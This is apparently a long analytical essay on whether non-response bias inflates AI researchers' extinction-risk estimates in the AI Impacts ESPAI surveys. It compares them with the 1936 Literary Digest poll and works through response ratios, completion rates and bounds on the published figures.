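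Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the association that runs the AAAI conference, is the best example of a researcher who refused to take part. He told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined after reading the questions. Many of them, he said, came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build HLMI, which not every researcher accepts. If many sceptics reacted as he did, the published figures overstate concern.

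Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who email to ask her for more work. She suspects that such surveys attract people who get less email and people who are "keen to have their voices heard", and hence more junior researchers. Lusinchi thinks a similar wish to be heard moved Landon's supporters to answer the 1936 poll. But lack of time skews the results only if busy people hold different views, and Mitchell does not say that they worry less about extinction. She also faults the list for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics.

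Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has studied effective altruists' campaigns on AI, says that some people in the field resent the attention to existential risk and no longer want effective altruists to set the agenda. Funders associated with the movement have supported AI Impacts, so sceptics might refuse to take its surveys. She does not claim in the article that this kept anyone from replying, but if it did, the people who stayed away would mostly be sceptics. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace responds to concerns about funding by saying that money for such work is easy to find, and that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on paying respondents to reduce bias and then introduce bias to please a donor. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of slanting the results, but it doesn't address the possibility that the funders' reputation puts some researchers off.

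### Too weak a link between opinion and replying

Grace's main defence is that most recipients of the ESPAI invitation did not know the survey would ask about risk. The invitation did not mention it, so the risk questions could not have influenced their decision to respond. In contrast, anyone who picked up a Digest ballot could see that it was about the election.

She concedes that recipients may learn the subject by recognising her name, remembering an earlier round, following the links to past results, or looking at the first pages before they answer anything. But she thinks each of these effects is small. According to AI Impacts, only about 15% of people who look at the questions leave without answering any. For 2023 that would be roughly 490 people, or 3% of those who did not reply. Even lilly called the vague wording "the right call".

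The wording may give less protection in future. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September 2026, when millions of people learned, after a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, that AI researchers calculate odds of human extinction. A researcher who now gets an email about the future of AI is more likely to guess what is in the survey. The panic came too late to affect the 2023 answers or the 2024 answers, which AI Impacts had long promised and has now published in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

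Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who answered lilly in the forum thread, also argued in the surveys' defence that if people take part for the money, their opinions have less effect on whether they reply. Suppose that without payment 15% of worried researchers would reply and 5% of the rest, making the worried three times as likely to reply. If $50 persuades another 10% of each group, the rates become 25% and 15%, and the worried are only 1.67 times as likely to reply. This works only if payment adds to the two rates in this way. If it doubled both, the worried would still be three times as likely to reply. Christiano also accepted that payment could bring in too many academics and junior employees.

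His broader complaint was that lilly had not said how large the bias might be. If worried researchers were, for example, three times as likely to reply, the roughly 40% who gave a 10% chance of catastrophe would really be about 20%. He wrote that this would be a significant revision but "probably comparable to other sources of error". He found a threefold difference implausible and said even a twofold one would surprise him. The largest differences in response rates he saw between demographic groups, such as junior and senior authors, were about 1.5-fold. He expected opinion to affect response rates by about as much, in either direction, so the real figure might be 30% or 50%.

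A twofold effect, he added, would imply "a very serious piranha problem". He did not explain the phrase, which comes from the statistician Andrew Gelman. Gelman's point is that a single outcome has room for only a few large, independent influences, just as a tank has room for only a few piranhas before they start to eat each other. The decision to answer a survey can serve as an illustration. Suppose that several unrelated traits each double a researcher's chance of replying, that half of all researchers have any given trait, and that 15% reply overall. Each trait raises the average reply rate to 1.5 times what it would be if nobody had the trait, but it raises the rate of people who have it to 2 times. So with *k* such traits, a person who has all of them replies with probability

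0.15 × (2 / 1.5)^*k*

This is 84% for six traits and 112% for seven. It can't exceed 100%, so at most six unrelated traits can each double the chance of replying. By the same reasoning, at most four can each triple it.

Dozens of things might affect whether a researcher answers an email about AI progress, including workload, seniority, country, employer, how much $50 matters to them, and a dislike of questionnaires. Most of these seem at least as relevant as an opinion about extinction. They can't all have twofold effects, so the typical effect must be much smaller, and without special evidence we should expect the effect of opinion to be small too.

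The piranha argument is a good reason to start from a modest estimate, but opinion could still be one of the few strong influences. The argument also counts only unrelated traits, so age and worry would not count separately among the six if younger academics are both more worried and more willing to reply. Most importantly, it assumes that opinion about risk is only indirectly connected with replying. That is true if the invitation hid the subject, but not otherwise, so the argument adds little to Grace's point about the invitation.

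The Digest poll is also an awkward example for Christiano. A response ratio is how many times likelier the holders of one view are to answer than everyone else who was asked. In Lusinchi's weighted figures, Landon's supporters were 1.74 times as likely to reply as Roosevelt's, and Cahalan found a twofold difference in Cedar Rapids. One of the worst failures in polling history therefore happened with a response ratio of about 2, well short of the 3 that Christiano dismissed. He can reply that voters felt more strongly about Roosevelt than researchers do about extinction, and that voters knew what they were being asked. Both claims are plausible, but a general sense of how large such effects tend to be does not establish either.

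Christiano also wrote that even if non-response spoils the absolute numbers, it interferes less with comparisons between questions or between years. But comparisons between years are reliable only if the bias stays about the same, and the Digest's bias changed. Between 1932 and 1936, the Republican share rose by 16.9 points in the Digest's polls but fell by 3.1 points in the elections, so the polls got the direction of the trend wrong.

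### Respondents who were guessing

Dietterich's criticism would apply even if everyone surveyed responded. He doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully before giving a number, and he notes that nobody asks them to justify it. He would rather see funding for research that assesses each risk and benefit in detail.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it "emphasizes baseless speculation about human extinction" because it specifies no mechanism, and that its scenarios leave unclear what the imagined AI could do and when. He thinks such talk draws attention away from more urgent problems. The results therefore include answers from at least one severe critic. More respondents would not have resolved his objection, because it concerns the survey's questions.

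Other evidence also suggests that the numbers are unreliable. Joshua Blake, another commenter under Grace's post, suspected that many people wrote 5% to mean "small chance, don't know". *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) cites an earlier study by the Institute in which the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events. That 750,000-fold difference makes a response ratio of 2 or 3 look trivial. AI Impacts replies that the effect has turned up only once, to Grace's knowledge, and that someone who thinks the chance is tiny but wants to enter a whole number would put 0% or 1%, not 5%.

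*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a forum post, describes the way machine learning researchers talk in public as "wildly out of step" with a survey in which half the respondents gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Participation bias could explain the mismatch, if worried researchers were more likely to reply. A commenter on the post suggests another explanation, that the reported probabilities may not reflect considered beliefs at all. In that case the same people could answer 10% on a questionnaire and go on working as if the risk were negligible, and the mismatch would remain even if every researcher replied.

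Christiano largely agrees. He thinks the typical researcher has not thought seriously about AI's effects, and calls this a much larger complication than non-response. O'Donovan's team, writing for Responsible AI UK, values researchers' views as evidence of how they perceive risks rather than as predictions.

Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and does not claim that they are reliable, but she gives two reasons to collect them. First, the survey shows that some people who work in AI worry about extinction. People have often said that none do, which would be reassuring if it were true. Second, any policy on AI depends on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

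Her first reason holds even under the most extreme participation bias. About 1,000 people in 2023 gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. If every non-respondent disagreed with them, they would still be more than 5% of the researchers AI Impacts reached. The claim that a *typical* researcher sees a serious risk could be wrong under such bias, because it depends on what the 85% who did not respond think. Her second reason requires more, because the guesses can improve policy only if they contain some real information about the future, which Dietterich doubts.

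### The argument from 1936, premise by premise

The comparison with the Digest can now be stated in full.

1. *The Digest's poll failed largely because Landon's supporters were likelier to reply.* None of the three views needs to deny this. The evidence supports it, although errors in the mailing list may have mattered as much.
2. *AI Impacts, like the Digest, heard from only a minority of the people it asked.* Everyone accepts this.
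3. *Researchers knew enough about the survey for their views on AI risk to affect whether they replied.* Grace and Christiano deny this for most recipients. Dietterich's refusal shows that it was true of some.
4. *Worried researchers were likelier to reply than unworried ones.* The critics of the response rate believe this. Christiano thinks the direction is unclear.
5. *The difference was large enough to change what people conclude from the results.* Christiano denies this. The claim that lilly defends is weaker, namely that nobody can rule it out.
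6. *If everyone had replied, the results would have been a good guide to the future.* Dietterich and van Erven deny this, and Grace asserts only a weak form of it.

On this view, participation bias makes ESPAI an untrustworthy guide to the future of AI, just as it made the Digest poll an untrustworthy guide to the election.

In 1936 the sixth premise was nearly true by definition, because voters decide elections and an accurate count of their intentions predicts the result. AI researchers do not decide by vote whether AI causes a catastrophe, so even a flawless survey would measure only their opinions. Without that premise, the comparison can still support the narrower conclusion that ESPAI misdescribes what AI researchers believe. That conclusion depends on the premises about what recipients knew and how it affected their replies, and the 1936 poll provides no evidence for either. The Digest's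 failure shows that a response ratio of about 2 can occur when people know and care about the subject, but not that one occurred in ESPAI.

### The facts in dispute

Part of the disagreement is about where the burden of proof lies. To lilly, a survey that cannot exclude a large bias should hardly change anyone's mind, while Christiano would estimate the likely bias and adjust for it. His approach wastes less information, but it is only as good as the estimate, which depends on facts that the two sides never settled:

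- How many recipients knew or guessed that the survey covered extinction before they decided whether to reply?
- Were worried researchers likelier to reply, and if so, by what ratio?
- How large would that ratio have to be to overturn the results that people quote?
- Do people who have thought hard about the risks give different answers? Christiano's impression is that they are, if anything, more worried. If so, careless answers would not explain the concern.
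- How accurate have AI researchers' earlier forecasts been?

In the forum thread, lilly proposed writing to a random 4,000 researchers and offering each about $100. Christiano, on the other side of the argument, agreed that a smaller, better-paid sample could measure the bias. Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". lilly found that hard to believe and asked whether the drop was statistically significant, but the exchange ended without an answer.

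## Does concern about AI make researchers more likely to reply?

Nobody has asked the researchers who ignored ESPAI what they think about extinction, so the evidence on whether their views differ from the respondents' is all indirect. Most of it comes from AI Impacts, which ran the survey. This evidence suggests the median of 5% is unlikely to be the result of worried researchers being especially eager to reply. It is much weaker on whether dismissive researchers were less likely to reply, which would inflate the figures just as much.

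### When the subject of a survey affects who answers

*Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation* (Groves, Singer and Corning, 2000) argues that people decide whether to take a survey based on features such as its subject, sponsor, length and payment. People differ in how much they care about each feature, and a feature can sway them only if they notice it before they decide. On this theory, a survey's subject causes participation bias only if recipients know what it is and the people it attracts or repels hold different views from the rest.

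Groves, Presser and Dipko tested part of this in *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* (2004). They asked people who probably cared about a particular subject, such as teachers, new parents and political donors, to take a survey on either that subject or another one. The odds of cooperating were about 40% higher when the subject matched the person's likely interest. If 14% of uninterested AI researchers answer a survey, 40% higher odds would mean that 18.6% of interested ones do, a response ratio of about 1.3. In *Experiments in Producing Nonresponse Bias* (2006), Groves and colleagues tried to create this bias deliberately by advertising subjects that would appeal to some recipients more than others, and got mixed results.

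Those experiments did not survey scientists about their own field, so 1.3 is only a rough guide. Grace and colleagues cite a survey of climate researchers as evidence that low response rates are common in surveys of scientists. This is relevant to ESPAI's 15% response rate, but not to whether its sample is biased.

### What the invitation gave away

According to the theory, ESPAI's vague invitation is its best protection. The emails did give clues to the subject by naming some of the organisers and their affiliations (the University of Oxford, AI Impacts and the University of Bonn) and linking to earlier rounds. But few people would have learned from the links that the survey asked about extinction. AI Impacts says that one link in 2023 led to the abstract of the 2016 paper, which covers only timelines, and another to a page on the 2022 survey that doesn't mention extinction until some way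 down.

If concern about AI affects who replies, it is more likely to do so because researchers recognize the survey. The paper on the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, and a random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors had received the 2022 survey.

In 2022, Katja Grace of AI Impacts tested small batches of invitations with different logos. Some carried the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning that AI could end humanity, or of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. Others carried AI Impacts' own logo or none. Every combination of logos got a response rate of 8–9% before reminders. The wording of the affiliations made more difference. "Oxford" alone did especially well, and "Oxford" with the Future of Humanity Institute did especially badly. Grace treats this as noise, which it may well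 be in batches that small, but the same result could appear if the institute's name put people off.

Equal response rates would not show that the logo had no effect on who replied. A logo that attracted ten worried researchers and put off ten sceptics would change the results without changing the rate. Comparing the answers given under each logo would be more useful, but AI Impacts reports only the rates.

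A better argument compares later surveys with the one in 2016, when the organisers were almost unknown. The table of responses in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that round, already shows a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes. If recognition had been drawing in worried researchers since then, the median should have risen. But the median can stay the same even when responses change. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5%, and that share could have fallen by several points without moving the median.

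The invitation did not mention the questions about extinction, but it did mention "the future of AI progress", which is the subject of the HLMI question. Researchers who expect dramatic progress may be more willing to take such a survey than those who think the topic is hype. The forecast of HLMI by 2047 is therefore more exposed to this selection bias than the extinction figures are, although critics have focused on extinction.

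### People who opened the survey and left

In 2023, 3,270 people opened the survey, and 492 of them answered nothing. Another 15,189 people with working addresses never opened it. If opinions about AI kept many researchers away, those researchers decided from the email alone. Many of the people who never opened the survey presumably didn't read the email either, so they couldn't have reacted to its topic.

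The 492 are the only non-respondents who are known to have opened the survey. They could see at most three pages before the software required an answer, and AI Impacts points out that only the third page mentioned extinction. Some will have left because the survey looked long or a meeting was about to start. Suppose, though, that all 492 would have given extremely bad outcomes less than 5%. Adding them to the 2,704 people who answered that question lowers the share who gave at least 10%:

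0.38 × 2,704 / (2,704 + 492) = 32%

The share who gave at least 5% would fall from 58% to 49%, which would push the median just below 5%. Even this small group could have shifted the median, but only if almost all of them were unconcerned.

Few people who started the survey dropped out. Of the 2,778 respondents, 2,650 (95%) finished, and only 74 answered at least one other question but not the one about HLMI's long-run effect. That was the only question respondents could not skip, so anyone who objected to it had to answer or leave. AI Impacts calculates that even if the missing people were always the least worried, the true medians would be at what are now the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the two sets of extinction questions, where the answers are still 5%.

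AI Impacts also argues from the completion rate that few researchers refused the survey because they disliked questions about extinction. If many had, others would have quit on reaching those questions, and very few did. This is good evidence about researchers who didn't expect the questions, but weaker evidence about those who recognised the survey and objected to it, because they would not have opened it. The $50 payment also gave people who had started the survey a reason to finish it.

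The completion rate was much lower in 2022. Grace and colleagues report that 73% of that year's 738 respondents finished, and only 559 answered the question about HLMI's long-run effect. Of those 559, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least 10%, compared with 38% in 2023. If everyone who left before answering would have given a lower number, the shares become

- 0.48 × 559 / 738 = 36% in 2022
- 0.38 × 2,704 / 2,778 = 37% in 2023

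The whole fall in concern between the two rounds could therefore come from a change in who stayed long enough to answer. There is no evidence that the people who quit the 2022 survey were unconcerned, and a real change of opinion is at least as plausible. But the 95% completion rate that AI Impacts finds reassuring doesn't apply to the earlier survey.

### What public records show about non-respondents

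For the 2023 round, the organisers drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. They used public sources to make their best guesses at each person's gender, region, citation count, PhD start year, and whether the person worked in industry or academia.

They reported some of the results as a comparison between respondents and non-respondents and others as a comparison with the average response rate, so the published percentages are not on the same scale. Industry researchers, for example, were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. If *p* is their share of non-respondents, their share of everyone invited is

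0.15 × 0.61*p* + 0.85 × *p* = 0.94*p*

Their response rate was therefore about 10%, which is 65% of the average (0.61 / 0.94). The table gives the response rates of all four groups, calculated the same way.

| Group | Published comparison | Implied response rate | How respondents in the group answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | 10% | Median of 5% for extinction, the same as academics |
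| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | 10% | Less extreme expectations, good or bad |
| Over 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to reply as the average | 10% | 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5%, against 58% of everyone |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to reply as the average | 13% | HLMI about 11 years sooner; median of 10% for extinction |

Mitchell was right to suspect that such surveys attract junior people, since highly cited researchers replied at about two-thirds of the average rate. This matters little for the results, because those who did reply were about as worried as everyone else. Among those with over 10,000 citations, 56% gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%. Experience makes a bit more difference, with 48% of people who had spent 20 years or more in their current field giving that answer. The organisers looked up citations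 for only 369 respondents, so gaps of a few points between such groups could easily be due to chance. Women made up only about a tenth of either sample, so their low response rate can't have changed the totals much either.

Comparing repliers with non-repliers using public records can detect bias only if the bias is related to something in those records, which usually don't include a researcher's opinion about extinction. In the 1936 poll, Landon's supporters replied about twice as often as Roosevelt's, even among people who owned both a car and a telephone. Comparing repliers and non-repliers by what they owned would have missed that difference.

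### Respondents who had barely thought about the subject

AI Impacts' strongest defence relies on a question about how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The options ran from "very little" ("I can't remember thinking about this") to "a great deal" ("This has been a particular interest of mine").

Only 10.3% of respondents chose "a great deal". Nearly everyone who works on AI safety would presumably have done so, which makes 10.3% a rough ceiling on that community's share of the sample. AI Impacts accepts that its members are probably keener than most to take part. A handful of people even wrote in to check that their safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation. But there are too few of them to account for the results. Suppose that everyone who chose "a great deal" gave extremely bad outcomes at least 10%, and remove them all. The share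 of the remaining respondents who gave at least 10% is then

(38 − 10.3) / (100 − 10.3) = 31%

and 53% of them still gave at least 5%, so the median doesn't move. This correction is far too severe, since people with a particular interest in the subject belong to the target population like anyone else, and some of them are optimists.

AI Impacts goes further and excludes everyone who had given the subject at least a moderate amount of thought. The remaining respondents had thought about it "very little" or "a little", meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median for extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who have barely thought about a risk are unlikely to spend fifteen minutes on a survey because they fear it. If people with a strong interest in the subject had been raising the median, removing them should have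 lowered it.

That rules out one explanation for the 5%, but nonresponse could still have skewed it. Dietterich, who declined after reading the questions, had clearly thought about the subject, so he would not have been in the low-thought group had he taken part. The absence of Dietterich and any other informed sceptics raises the figure for the whole sample, and we can't tell by how much from any subset of the people who replied.

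The low-thought group could itself be a skewed sample. Suppose that, of 1,000 researchers who have barely considered the matter, 400 would give extinction at least a 5% chance if asked and 600 would give it less. Their true median is below 5%. If 20% of the 400 reply and 10% of the 600, the survey gets 80 replies from the first group and 60 from the second, and the median reply is at least 5%. This could happen even if the researchers didn't know the survey was about risk. Some may think speculating about the future is a waste of time, and so both ignore an email about the future of AI and give dramatic outcomes low probabilities. Nobody has measured whether that happens. A twofold difference in response rates seems a lot to expect from such a vague attitude, but a smaller one would not be surprising.

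### An error in the published figures

The appendix to the 2023 paper has another set of figures on how prior thought relates to concern, but they can't be right as printed. They cover 621 respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts, and 1,113 who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal". The percentages are the share of each group that gave a particular outcome of HLMI more than a 10% chance, and the medians come from the next table in the appendix.

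| | Thought little | Thought a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an extremely good outcome more than 10% | 68% | 41% |
| Median for an extremely good outcome | 10% | 15% |
| Gave an extremely bad outcome more than 10% | 34% | 71% |
| Median for an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |

If 71% of a group gives an outcome a probability above 10%, the group's median must be above 10%, but the appendix lists it as 5%. The figures for extremely good outcomes also conflict in both columns. A simple mix-up of labels can't explain this, because the medians require at least three of the four percentages to be 50% or lower, and only two are.

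The survey's main result suggests that the percentages are wrong and the medians are sound. Across all 2,704 people who answered, 38% gave extremely bad outcomes at least 10%, which is about 1,028 people. The percentages for the two groups alone imply

0.34 × 621 + 0.71 × 1,113 = 1,001

The remaining 27 people would have to include everyone in the two groups who answered exactly 10%, a popular round number, and everyone among the other 970 or so respondents who answered 10% or more. The organisers have made the anonymised data public, so a recount could settle the correct percentages. Until someone publishes one, the claim that people who have thought more are about twice as likely to expect a serious chance of disaster should carry no weight.

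The evidence supports a milder version of the claim. On the questions about extinction, Grace and colleagues report a median answer of 9% among people who had thought a lot or a great deal about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little about it. This supports Christiano's impression that people who think harder about the risks are, if anything, more worried. Grace and colleagues caution that worry could instead be what leads people to think about the risks.

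The four-point gap also allows a rough estimate of how much interest in the topic could matter. If the head counts are correct, people who had thought a lot or a great deal made up about 42% of those who finished. If they were 1.3 times as likely to reply as everyone else, the ratio suggested by the experiments of Groves, Presser and Dipko, they would be about 36% of all the researchers invited. Because the two groups' medians are 9% and 5%, changing the mix by six points would barely alter the overall figure. Interest in the subject, as distinct from opinions about it, is therefore unlikely to have distorted the extinction results much.

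### Evidence of selection in each direction

The clearest sign that the survey understates concern is the lower response rate in Asia. People there were 84% as likely as the average to reply, and respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than other respondents. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 10%, compared with 5% for people who had studied in Europe or North America. AI Impacts infers that respondents to an unbiased survey would expect HLMI sooner and consider AI more dangerous.

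The inference is sound but limited, since reweighting by region would move the HLMI date by less than a year. It also mixes current location with place of education. The journal paper describes the people who were less likely to reply as being in Asia, but the answers are broken down by where respondents took their first degree, and many researchers who studied in Asia now work elsewhere. Respondents educated in Asia also didn't show higher concern on every question. They gave extremely bad long-run outcomes from HLMI the same median of 5% as everyone else and were more hopeful about extremely good ones.

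There is less evidence that sceptics stay away, but it is more direct. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a link to explain why, and twelve used it. Two of them said that, among other reasons, they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. They were worried about advocacy for slowing AI down, and about "long-term" risks taking attention from "systemic problems". Both objections sound like they came from people who would have given extinction a low probability.

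Two out of twelve is one in six, but with so few people the 95% interval runs from 2% to 48%. The twelve also selected themselves from tens of thousands of non-respondents, and people with a grievance are more likely to click on such a link than people who are just busy. Based on this poll, AI Impacts puts the share of non-respondents with motives like these at about 10%, and considers even that unlikely.

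We can still estimate the effect of such proportions by applying them to the 15,681 non-respondents of 2023. The estimate assumes that every objector would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, and that all the other non-respondents would have answered like the people who replied.

| Objectors among non-respondents | Gave at least 10% | Gave at least 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 58% |
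| One in ten | 35% | 53% |
| One in six | 33% | 50% |

AI Impacts is right that the effect would be small. Even at one in six, a third of researchers would give extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, although the median would be close to falling below 5%. The calculation covers only people who refuse on principle, and leaves out the larger, less clearly defined group who would have found the time if they had cared more about the subject. AI Impacts notes that an answer such as "don't have time" can hide this lack of interest.

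The problem may be greater in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, which had 1,580 respondents. If the invitations went to tens of thousands of people, the response rate was probably well below the 15% of 2023. The survey was also better known by then.

### How ESPAI's invitation differed from the Digest's ballot

Both conditions in Groves's theory held in 1936, when recipients knew the subject and Roosevelt's opponents were most eager to reply. The Digest paid nothing for a reply, so recipients had little reason to answer except their views on the election. Even under these conditions, the response ratio was only about 2.

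Most people who got the ESPAI email in 2023 had less to react to, because they saw a bland subject and an offer of $50. Nine in ten participants did not call the social impacts of advanced AI a particular interest. The far higher estimates in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* suggest that answers can be very different when people know the subject in advance, although that audience also differed from ESPAI's respondents in many other ways.

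A response ratio as high as the Digest's therefore seems unlikely for ESPAI in 2023. The evidence fits a ratio between 1 and 1.5 in favour of worried researchers, although this range is a judgement rather than a measurement. Sceptics' refusals seem to explain more of the imbalance than enthusiasts' eagerness to reply. Cahalan could check the Digest's ratio by telephoning people on its list. AI Impacts also has the names and addresses of its non-respondents, but so far it has looked up only their careers.

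## How strong would selection have to be to change the results?

If worried researchers were more likely to answer ESPAI, the published figures overstate how worried the field is. The evidence is consistent with a response ratio between 1 and 1.5, compared with 1.74 for Landon's supporters in 1936, but nobody has measured it. We can still calculate what the true figures would be at each ratio, and so see which findings depend on the ratio being small. These calculations are not evidence of what the ratio actually was.

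### From the people who replied to everyone asked

Take any view that a person either holds or doesn't, such as preferring Landon, or giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Let *p* be the share of everyone asked who hold it. Let *a* be the proportion of holders who reply, and *b* the proportion of everyone else who reply. Holders who reply then make up *pa* of everyone asked, and the other repliers make up (1 − *p*)*b*. Dividing one by the other gives the odds among respondents, meaning the number who hold the view for each one who doesn't:

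*pa* / ((1 − *p*)*b*) = (*a* / *b*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Since *a* / *b* is the response ratio,

odds among respondents = response ratio × odds among everyone asked

In Lusinchi's weighted figures, Landon had 57.1% of the replies and 43.4% of the whole list, so the ratio was

(57.1 / 42.9) / (43.4 / 56.6) = 1.331 / 0.767 = 1.74

The overall response rate does not appear in the identity, so a ratio of 1.74 turns 43.4% into 57.1% whether 25% or 5% of the people asked reply. A high response rate helps only by limiting how large the ratio can be, because no group can reply at a rate above 100%.

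### ESPAI's figures at different ratios

For ESPAI, we know how respondents answered and want to estimate how everyone asked would have answered, so we divide the odds by the ratio. In 2023, 58% of respondents (57.8% before rounding) gave extremely bad outcomes of HLMI at least a 5% chance, or odds of 1.370. If people with that view were 1.74 times as likely to reply as the others, as Landon's supporters were, the odds among everyone asked were 1.370 / 1.74 = 0.787, or 44%. The same division lowers the share who gave at least a 10% chance from 38% to 26%.

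The table repeats this calculation for other ratios. Its last column uses the separate question about AI causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The top row shows the opposite case, in which unworried researchers were 1.5 times as likely to reply as worried ones.

| Response ratio | Extremely bad outcome, at least 5% | Extremely bad outcome, at least 10% | Extinction or disempowerment, at least 10% |
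|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 67% | 48% | 57% |
| 1 (as published) | 58% | 38% | 47% |
| 1.3 | 51% | 32% | 41% |
| 1.5 | 48% | 29% | 37% |
| 1.74 (Digest) | 44% | 26% | 34% |
| 2 | 41% | 23% | 31% |
| 3 | 31% | 17% | 23% |

Christiano's rough figures in the forum thread are close to those the identity gives. For a threefold ratio, he cut 40% to about 20%, and the identity gives odds of 0.667 / 3 = 0.222, or 18%. For a 1.5-fold ratio in either direction, he gave 30% and 50%, and the identity gives 31% and 50%.

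The identity also gives the response rates needed for a threefold ratio. For 38% of respondents to be worried when only 17% of everyone asked were, with 15% replying overall, about 34% of the worried researchers and 11% of the rest would have had to reply. Christiano had reason to find such a large gap implausible, since the email said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress".

Each column applies the ratio at its own dividing line, so a row does not describe a single consistent pattern of replying. If people who would give at least 5% were 1.74 times as likely to reply as those who would give less, with no differences inside either group, the ratio at the 10% line would be only 1.50. This is because people who would give at least 5% but less than 10% fall below that line and would also be more likely to reply. The true share giving at least 10% would then be 29% rather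 than 26%.

### Which findings would survive

Solving the identity for the ratio gives the point at which a claim about the people asked stops being true.

| Claim about everyone asked | Fails if the ratio exceeds |
|---|---|
| Median for extinction through inability to control AI is at least 10% | 1.04 |
| Over a third give extremely bad outcomes at least 10% | 1.23 |
| Median for extremely bad outcomes is at least 5% | 1.37 |
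| Over a quarter give extremely bad outcomes at least 10% | 1.84 |
| Over a fifth give extremely bad outcomes at least 10% | 2.45 |
| Over a tenth give extremely bad outcomes at least 10% | 5.5 |

The medians are the most quoted figures and among the least secure. Only 51% of respondents gave loss of control a probability of at least 10%, so almost any overrepresentation of worried researchers would have been enough to raise the median to 10%. The 5% median for extremely bad outcomes is more secure, but selection could account for it if researchers who would give at least 5% were 1.37 times as likely to reply as the rest. The evidence allows a ratio that large, which would take reply rates of 17.3% and 12.7%, a gap of less than 5 points.

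The same threshold looks even closer in terms of opinions. Respondents are 15% of the people asked, so the median stays at 5% or more only if at least

(50 − 0.15 × 57.8) / 0.85 = 48.6%

of non-respondents would also have given at least 5%. Non-respondents would therefore need to be about 9 points less worried than respondents to overturn it. In Lusinchi's figures, support for Landon was 18 points lower among people who ignored the Digest's ballot than among people who returned it.

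If all 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing were unworried, the worried share would fall from 57.8% to 49%. Among people who opened the survey, all of the worried would then have answered but only 70% of the others, a ratio of 1.43. The median would fall below 5% only if at least 457 of the 492 were unworried. That is unlikely, but the remaining 15,189 non-respondents could produce the same imbalance with a much less lopsided split between worried and unworried.

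If the median did fall below 5%, it would probably stay above zero. Grace and colleagues report that 64% of respondents gave non-zero probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so at least 64% gave extremely bad outcomes some chance. For the median among all researchers to be zero, those who gave such outcomes some chance would have to have been more than 1.78 times as likely to respond as those who gave them none. Even selection as strong as the Digest's would leave the median just above zero.

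The finding that a large minority of researchers are worried is much more secure. Even at the top of the plausible range, 29% of researchers would give extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, and getting that share below a tenth would take a selection ratio three times the Digest's. It is therefore safer to report that over a quarter of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of disaster than that the median researcher sees a 5% chance, though newspapers more often report the median.

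### With no assumption about the ratio

Without any assumption about the ratio, the share of contacted researchers who give extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance could be anywhere from 5.7% to 90.7%, depending on whether none or all of the non-respondents would. The width of this range equals the share of people who didn't reply, whatever the respondents said. The same arithmetic puts Landon's support on the Digest's mailing list between 13.6% and 89.8%, a range that contains Lusinchi's estimate of 43.4%.

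The ends of ESPAI's range would require very strange behaviour. If only 5.7% of the researchers on the list were worried, all of them replied, along with about 10% of the others, making the worried researchers about 10 times as likely to reply. If 90.7% were worried, every unworried researcher replied, and they were 16 times as likely to reply as the worried ones. The survey's answers cannot exclude these extremes, but nothing known about the survey makes them likely.

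The bounds also show that a conventional response-rate rule would give little protection against selection. If 60% of researchers had replied and 38% of them had given at least 10%, the ratio could still have been as high as 2.1. So a survey could meet the standard of the medical journals that lilly cited and still have stronger selection than the Digest's. To guarantee the 5% median without assuming anything about the people who didn't reply, ESPAI would have needed replies from 50 / 57.8 = 87% of the people it asked.

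### Dates

Forecasts of when HLMI will arrive are numbers and not yes-or-no views, so they need a more general formula. Suppose that each person on the list has some chance of replying. Apart from random variation, the average answer among respondents is the average of (chance of replying × answer), divided by the average chance of replying. Subtracting the average answer of everyone asked leaves

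bias = covariance of chance of replying and answer / average chance of replying

The covariance measures how much two quantities move together. To calculate it, we multiply each person's difference from the average on one quantity by their difference from the average on the other, then average the products.

For example, suppose that half of all researchers expect HLMI in 2035 and half in 2060, which makes the true average 2047.5. People who expect it soon may find a survey about AI progress more interesting, so let 18% of them reply and 12% of the others. The average reply rate is 15%. The early half are 3 points above it and 12.5 years before the average date, and the late half are 3 points below it and 12.5 years after, so both products are −0.375:

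bias = −0.375 / 0.15 = −2.5 years

The survey would report 2045. Counting heads gives the same answer, because 60% of the replies would come from the early half.

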